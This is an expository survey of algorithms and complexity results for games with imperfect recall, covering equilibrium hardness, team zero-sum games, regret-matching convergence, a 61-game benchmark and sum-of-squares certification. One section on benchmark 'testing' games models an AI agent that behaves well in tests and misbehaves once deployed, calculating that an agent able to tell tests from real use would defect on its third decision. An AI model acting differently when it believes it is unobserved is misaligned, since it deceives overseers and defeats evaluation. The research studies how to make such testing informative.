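CDT equilibria always exist, and finding one is PPAD-complete. Finding an equilibrium is already that hard in two-player games with perfect recall, so imperfect recall does not put the problem in a harder complexity class here.

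Removing chance from the game does not make any of these problems easier, because an absentminded player can imitate a coin toss. The player moves twice at the same infoset, where left-right leads to one branch, right-left leads to the other, and making the same move twice gives a payoff of 0. The two branches are equally likely whatever the player's strategy, and if both have positive payoffs, the player's best strategy is to choose left and right with equal probability.

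### Computing the value of recall

Berker and colleagues, including Anagnostides, proved that the value of recall is NP-hard to compute under each of the three equilibrium concepts, even with one player. For optimal play, this follows from the older results. The payoff with perfect recall is quick to compute, so anyone who knew the value of recall could work out the forgetful player's optimal payoff, which is NP-hard to find.

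Their new proofs use a reduction from 3SAT to show that, for the worst EDT and CDT equilibria, approximating the value of recall within any factor is NP-hard. Even an estimate that could be off by a factor of a million would be enough to solve 3SAT.

Choosing which memories to restore is also NP-hard, as the proof with three-item sets showed. In 2016, Christian Kroer and colleagues found a related result for the reverse task, simplifying a game with perfect recall into a smaller one. They showed that, within one well-behaved class of simplified games, it is hard to find the one with the smallest error bound.

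### A team of two against one adversary

Anagnostides has also studied teams, whose members together act like one forgetful player. Two teammates with a shared payoff and no opponent can look up the best entry in their payoff table. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium becomes CLS-complete when the two face a single adversary. The problem was already known to be in CLS, but completeness had been proved only for large teams.

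The proof starts from a two-player game in which both players have the same actions and always receive the same payoff, which doesn't change if they swap actions. Abheek Ghosh and Alexandros Hollender had shown that finding a symmetric equilibrium of such a game, in which both players use the same strategy, is CLS-complete. These equilibria are exactly the CDT equilibria of a single player who visits one infoset twice, so finding them is already a problem about forgetting.

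The adversary's job is to make the teammates play alike. Let x and y be their strategies, and let P(x, y) be their payoff in the original game, scaled to lie between 1 and M. For each action i, the adversary can bet that the first teammate plays it more often than the second, with probability zᵢ, or less often, with probability zᵢ′. It can also take a safe action, with probability z₀. Its payoff, which the team loses, is

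−P(x, y) + (M/ε) × Σᵢ (zᵢ − zᵢ′)(xᵢ − yᵢ) + M × z₀.

Suppose the three players are within ε² of an equilibrium. If the teammates' probabilities for some action differed by more than 2ε, the right bet would give the adversary more than 2M, while the safe action would give M. But either teammate could cancel every bet by copying the other, losing less than M in the original game. So the teammates' probabilities for each action can differ by at most 2ε.

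The bets must also be rare, or they would distort the original game. If the adversary often bet on one action, a teammate could gain by moving its probability for that action closer to the other teammate's. So in equilibrium the adversary plays safe with probability at least 1 − 18nε, where n is the number of original actions. The teammates are then playing almost the original game, and both playing y is an approximate symmetric equilibrium of it. A fast algorithm for the three-player game would therefore also solve Ghosh and Hollender's problem.

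Anagnostides and colleagues also constructed a three-player game of this kind with two actions per player. In its only exact equilibrium, one teammate plays its second action with an irrational probability, (9√3 − 11)/600, or about 0.8%.

They note that team zero-sum games can be seen as two-player zero-sum games with imperfect recall. One can infer a result about forgetful players from this by replacing the teammates with one player who moves twice and has forgotten the first move by the second. A deviation by one teammate corresponds to a change at one infoset, so the team's Nash equilibria become EDT equilibria, which are also CDT equilibria because there is no absentmindedness. Finding one is therefore CLS-hard, even if the player forgets only a single move and the opponent forgets nothing.

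The inference does not extend to Nash equilibria of the two-player game, where the forgetful player may change both moves together. In the penalty kick example, randomizing evenly is an equilibrium if two teammates each make one of the shooter's two picks, but a single shooter would deviate by picking the same side twice.

### Teams on both sides

The 2025 paper also considers symmetric games between two teams. With three players on each team, finding an equilibrium in which both teams play the same way is PPAD-complete, even at inverse-polynomial precision. This limits many learning algorithms. If both teams start from the same strategies, run the same deterministic algorithm and update at the same time, their strategies stay identical, so any equilibrium they reach is symmetric. No such algorithm can therefore find equilibria in these games in polynomial time unless every PPAD problem can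 be solved in polynomial time. The argument doesn't apply to algorithms in which the teams take turns updating.

In June 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with just two players on each side, even when asymmetric equilibria are allowed. The proof again forces players on the same side to use nearly identical strategies.

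The result holds at inverse-polynomial precision, at which games with a single adversary can be solved in polynomial time. By the same inference as before, finding a CDT equilibrium of a zero-sum game in which both players forget is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. The case of constant ε remains open.

A team with a common payoff and no opponent is a potential game, meaning that when one player deviates alone, a single function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that finding a non-randomized equilibrium that survives small mistakes is PLS-complete, as is finding an ordinary non-randomized Nash equilibrium. They also showed that checking whether a given equilibrium survives small mistakes is NP-hard, even with three players.

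### Kinds of forgetting that stay tractable

Some forgetting is harmless. A player has A-loss recall if everything it forgets can be traced to forgetting its own actions. This means that for any two nodes in an infoset, the player's histories are either identical or split where it chose different actions at the same earlier infoset. A player who has to match a forgotten first choice has A-loss recall, but Dory does not, because she forgets what chance did. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020), by Hugo Gimbert, Soumyajit Paul and B. Srivathsan, calls her kind of forgetting signal loss.

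One-player games with A-loss recall take polynomial time to solve. Without absentmindedness, some optimal strategy is deterministic, and a player who follows a deterministic strategy can work out its forgotten actions from that strategy. The player therefore does as well as it would with perfect recall.

This reasoning fails against an opponent, because the player may need to randomize and then cannot reconstruct what it did. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) showed that computing a best response still takes polynomial time, but that problems about finding the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff are NP-hard. Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is also NP-hard.

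Some games without A-loss recall gain it when their moves are reordered. In an example from *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025), chance rolls a die, Alice gets partial information about the roll and picks heads or tails, and then Bob picks without seeing anything. If we treat Alice and Bob as a single player, that player forgets what Alice learned. If Bob picks first, the player forgets only his choice. The swap doesn't change the payoff polynomial, since the order of the factors in a product doesn't matter. Gimbert and colleagues show how to detect in polynomial time when reordering works. They also show how to convert every game without absentmindedness into one with A-loss recall, but the new game may be exponentially larger.

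*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead converts zero-sum games with imperfect recall into games with perfect recall, which standard algorithms can solve. The conversion requires that players always know how many moves have passed, which excludes absentmindedness. Players use mixed strategies, so a team may coordinate its randomization before play.

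Their most compact representation has size at most proportional to N(b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where N is the number of nodes, b is the largest number of actions at any infoset, and k measures how much a player can forget. With two actions per infoset, the factor multiplying N is 9 for k = 1 but 177,147 for k = 10. In experiments on standard team games, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was low.

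## Which algorithms find CDT equilibria, and how well?

The CDT equilibria of a one-player game are the KKT points of its payoff polynomial, so a method that keeps increasing the payoff until small changes to the strategy barely improve it can find one approximately. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that improves the payoff fastest and, if the result is not a valid set of probabilities, moves to the nearest valid set. The user must choose the step size, and a bad choice makes the method slow or unstable.

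Regret matching (RM) has no step size to choose. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced it in 2000, and RM+, Oskari Tammelin's 2014 variant, became a central part of the programs that mastered poker. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, and in such games only the average of all the strategies RM has tried is sure to approach an equilibrium. The latest strategy may keep changing forever. A forgetful player needs the latest strategy to settle, and until recently nobody had proved whether it would.

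### One step of regret matching

Each infoset runs its own copy of the algorithm, with a running total called the regret for each action. The totals normally start at zero. One step goes as follows:

1. Play each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, keep the previous probabilities.
2. Compute the partial derivative of the game's payoff with respect to each action, which is the action's CDT score times the expected number of visits.
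3. Average these derivatives, weighted by the current probabilities. Add to each action's regret the difference between its own derivative and the average.

RM+ then resets any negative regret to zero. This is the only difference between the two.

In the absentminded driver game, the driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e, for an expected payoff of 4ce + c². The derivatives are 4e + 2c for continuing and 4c for exiting. At c = 1/2 they are 3 and 2, and their average, weighted by c and e, is 2.5, so the regrets become 0.5 and −0.5. RM+ resets the negative regret to zero, which sets c to 1. The derivatives are then 2 and 4, with a weighted average of 2. The regret for exiting rises to 2 while the regret for continuing stays at 0.5, so c falls to 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The next two values of c are about 0.656 and 0.664, close to the optimal 2/3. The payoff drops from 1.25 to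 1 and then to 0.68 before it reaches about 1.33.

Poker programs also run one copy of RM per infoset, but they weight the scores as if the player had been trying to reach that infoset. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this makes little sense under absentmindedness, since the player could be trying to reach the infoset once or several times. They use the gradient instead. One pass down the tree and one pass back up give all the derivatives, so each step takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

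### Why RM+ converges

RM and RM+ keep regret low, meaning that no fixed strategy would have scored much better against the gradients seen so far. Low regret does not guarantee a KKT point. Anagnostides and colleagues give an example in which a single probability cycles through 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, where the slopes are 2, −1, −2 and 1. The slopes sum to zero, and so do the products of slope and probability, which makes the regret zero. Yet the slope is steep at all four points, and none of them is close to an equilibrium.

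They proved that RM+ cannot get trapped like this. Their measure of distance from equilibrium is the KKT gap, which at one infoset is the largest derivative minus the average. For a game with a single infoset, the argument has four parts:

- If the gradient stayed fixed, a step would raise the payoff by at least gap²/R, where R is the sum of the regrets after the step.
- The gradient changes as the strategy moves, so a step can overshoot, as the driver's did. But the larger the regrets, the less a step moves the strategy. The possible loss from overshooting shrinks like 1/R², and the gain only like 1/R. Once the regrets pass a certain threshold, every step raises the payoff by at least gap²/(2R).
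- The sum of the squared regrets grows by at least gap² per step and never falls. RM+ can therefore take only a limited number of steps below the threshold while the gap is large.
- The regrets do not grow too fast either. With m actions, R is at most m√t after t steps. While the gap exceeds ε, step t therefore gains at least ε²/(2m√t), and T such steps gain at least ε²√T/(2m).

The total gain cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, so T is at most of order 1/ε⁴. If the regrets stay bounded, the same calculation gives 1/ε².

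With several infosets, the regrets at some may pass the threshold much later than at others, and one infoset with small regrets can undo the progress made at the rest. Starting all regrets above the threshold avoids this and keeps the bound at 1/ε⁴. However, the threshold depends on how quickly the gradient can change, so the user again has a parameter to set.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/ε⁸ on the number of steps T for a "lazy" version that starts from zero, as usual, and doesn't update an infoset while its gap is at most ε. At most about 1/ε² steps can involve an infoset that has small regrets and still needs updating. Between two such steps, the payoff can keep rising for at most about √T/ε² steps. Multiplying these bounds shows that T is at most about √T/ε⁴, and therefore at most about 1/ε⁸.

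Absentmindedness is part of the difficulty. Without it, the payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one infoset, so updating one infoset at a time cannot overshoot. RM+ with such updates then needs only about 1/ε⁴ steps, even from zero.

### Why plain RM can stall

RM does not reset negative regrets, so if an action did badly for a long time, RM does not play it again until its regret becomes positive. Suppose two actions have derivatives 1 and 0 but regrets −R and R. RM plays the worse action for about R more steps before it starts to play the better one.

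Anagnostides and colleagues built a game in which such delays multiply. Two players receive the same payoff, from a table with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on along a spiral and zeros almost everywhere else. From each number, the only way to improve is for one of the players to move to the next. While the players wait at one number, the actions they will need later build up larger and larger deficits. Getting past the number k takes at least (k − 2)!/2ᵏ⁻³ steps. With 20 actions per player on the spiral, the numbers run to 39, and getting past 38 alone takes more than 10³¹ steps.

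RM needs exponentially many steps in this game even if both players start by choosing uniformly at random. The result also applies directly to imperfect recall because the two players act like one forgetful player. RM+ needs only polynomially many steps in the same game.

### A set of test problems

Before the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, researchers had mostly studied absentmindedness with pen and paper. The benchmark has 61 one-player games in three groups, and the games range from 86 to about 23 million nodes.

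Twenty of the games model testing an AI agent in simulation. A test is informative only if the agent cannot tell it from real use. Emissions tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars failed this condition because the cars' software detected the tests and behaved differently during them. The agent must also forget each test, or it could use the number of past tests as a clue. Tests and real use therefore share an infoset, which makes the agent absentminded.

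In the smallest example, the tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. Bad conduct in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for bad conduct and 1 for good conduct. Let g be its probability of good conduct. It faces no test with probability 0.2, exactly one with probability 0.16 and two with probability 0.64 if it keeps passing. From this description, one can calculate its expected payoff as

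(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

At g = 0 the agent always misbehaves, and its payoff is 2. The slope there is −0.2, so behaving well slightly more often lowers the payoff, and g = 0 is a CDT equilibrium. The optimal strategy, g ≈ 0.55, is also a CDT equilibrium and has a payoff of about 2.43. A third, at g ≈ 0.02, has a payoff slightly below 2. An agent that cares only about its own payoff does best to behave well more than half the time, although it would always misbehave if there were no tests.

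Memory would undo much of this discipline, as it did for Bobble. An agent that could count its decisions would behave well twice and badly the third time, because a third decision cannot be a test. Its expected payoff would be 0.2 + 0.16 + 6.4 = 6.76, so the value of recall under optimal play is about 2.8. The larger games in this group have several test scenarios and rounds of deployment.

Another 23 games concern privacy. A system that looks for blood donors, for example, may need to ask about HIV status, and people will answer more readily if the system forgets those it turns down. In the benchmark, the agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable candidates. It remembers the suitable candidates it picks and forgets the others, so it may pick the same unsuitable candidate again. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss.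 If one of two candidates is suitable and the agent has two picks, its best strategy is to choose at random each time, which succeeds with probability 3/4.

The remaining 18 games are random trees, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They guard against conclusions that hold only for hand-picked problems.

### How the algorithms compare

Tewolde and colleagues ran seven first-order methods, which use only the gradient, and Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the global optimum. Four of the first-order methods were RM, RM+, gradient descent and AMSGrad, which adapts its steps to past gradients. The other three were "optimistic" or "predictive" variants, which use the last gradient as a prediction of the next one.

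Each run stopped when the KKT gap fell to 10⁻⁶ or after 6,000 steps or four hours (twelve for the three largest privacy games), whichever came first. Every first-order method started from 12 random strategies, and the results are medians. The two gradient descent methods used the best of four step sizes for each game, and AMSGrad used the best of 27 combinations of settings, while the RM family had no settings to tune.

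| Method | Best value found | Converged | Average rank, value | Average rank, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM+ | 70.5% | 90.2% | 3.79 | 2.70 |
| RM | 70.5% | 83.6% | 3.93 | 2.80 |
| Predictive RM+ | 70.5% | 80.3% | 3.81 | 3.99 |
| Predictive RM | 73.8% | 78.7% | 3.79 | 4.24 |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% | 4.16 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% | 4.99 | 5.08 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% | 5.28 | 5.84 |
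| Gurobi | 36.1% | 27.9% | 6.25 | 8.00 |

*Percentages are shares of the 61 games. "Best value found" includes ties, and lower ranks are better.*

RM+ has the best average rank for convergence, but AMSGrad converged in more games, 60 compared with 55 for RM+. AMSGrad's times are only for its best setting, so a user who had to search for that setting would wait longer.

The results also varied by type of game. In the testing games, all first-order methods reached the same values, and RM+ was often among the fastest. It solved the largest game in 7 minutes, compared with 21 for AMSGrad and 45 for gradient descent. In the large privacy games, AMSGrad usually converged first but to worse strategies. In one with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad took 23 minutes to reach a value of 15.87, while RM+ took over three hours to reach 16.36.

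On the random trees, AMSGrad often finished slightly ahead of RM+, contrary to the paper's claim that RM+ almost never ends with a lower value than the gradient methods. On one tree with 2 million nodes, AMSGrad reached a value of 0.97 and RM+ reached 0.93.

According to the abstract, the RM family is often faster than gradient descent "by orders of magnitude". On the two largest games that both RM+ and gradient descent finished, RM+ was about six and nine times as fast. The difference is larger where gradient descent ran out of time. In the privacy game with 2.2 million nodes, gradient descent still had a gap of 0.002 when it stopped, about two thousand times the target.

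Plain RM did almost as well as RM+ despite its exponential worst case, so the delays in the spiral game seem to be rare in games not designed to cause them. The bounds for RM+ are also far above what it needed in practice. At a gap of 10⁻⁶, 1/ε⁴ is 10²⁴ steps, but RM+ usually needed fewer than 6,000. The theorems also do not quite cover the version in the benchmark, which starts from zero and updates every infoset at every step. Prediction, which speeds up RM+ in zero-sum games, mostly slowed it down here.

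### Good and bad stopping points

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. Gurobi finished only 17 of the 61 games, and those were small. In the testing and privacy games among them, the first-order methods generally matched its optimal value. They did worse on random trees. On one with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a strategy worth 0.69, while RM+ stopped at 0.65 and gradient descent at 0.55.

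In the small testing example, RM+ can get stuck at a suboptimal equilibrium. Suppose it starts at g = 0.8, where the slope is negative. Only bad conduct has positive regret, so the next strategy is g = 0. That is a CDT equilibrium, and RM+ stays there with a payoff of 2. Gradient descent with small steps would move down from 0.8 and stop at the optimal 0.55.

Tewolde and colleagues construct games in which the RM family fails and gradient descent succeeds, and others in which the reverse happens. They also give a family of games in which both fail. The payoff in these games is (xᵏ − ε)²/ε for a probability x, and all the methods converge to x = 0 if they start below ε^(1/k). With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, this happens from 89% of starting points. The resulting payoff is 0.1, whereas x = 1 would give 8.1.

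### Proving that a strategy is optimal

Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, aim for the global optimum and a proof that nothing beats it. Their method looks for the smallest number t for which it can show that t minus the payoff is never negative. For the absentminded driver, t = 4/3 works because

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)²,

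and a square is never negative. The proof can also use the fact that probabilities are never negative. In the testing example, the optimal value minus the payoff is about 5.76(g − 0.553)²(g + 0.245), so no strategy can earn more than about 2.43.

A computer can search for such proofs by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which reliable algorithms exist. If polynomials of a given degree do not yield a tight bound, the next level of the method allows a higher degree. Zheng and colleagues show that the bounds converge to the optimal payoff. For almost all choices of payoffs, a version that adds the KKT conditions reaches that payoff after finitely many levels. In games without absentmindedness, a version restricted to strategies that do not randomize is exact by level ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the number of infosets.

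The method can also search for Nash equilibria in games with several players. It picks a candidate that satisfies every player's KKT conditions and checks whether any player can gain by deviating. If so, it rules the candidate out and tries another. In the limit, it either finds a Nash equilibrium or proves that none exists. RM+, by contrast, guarantees only a KKT point, even with one player.

Zheng and colleagues' method slows down sharply as the number of infosets grows. They tested it on one-player games with random payoff polynomials and three actions per infoset, and it found and certified the optimum in every game they report. With polynomials of degree 4, it took 0.02 seconds on average for two infosets but 44 minutes for nine. Some of the benchmark games have hundreds of infosets.

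In the smaller of these games, they also ran gradient descent from 100 random starts. On average, 71% to 88% of the runs reached the optimum, depending on the game's size and degree, but in some games only about 1% did. Even at 1%, 100 independent starts would have about a 63% chance of finding the optimum, but the user would have no proof that it was optimal.
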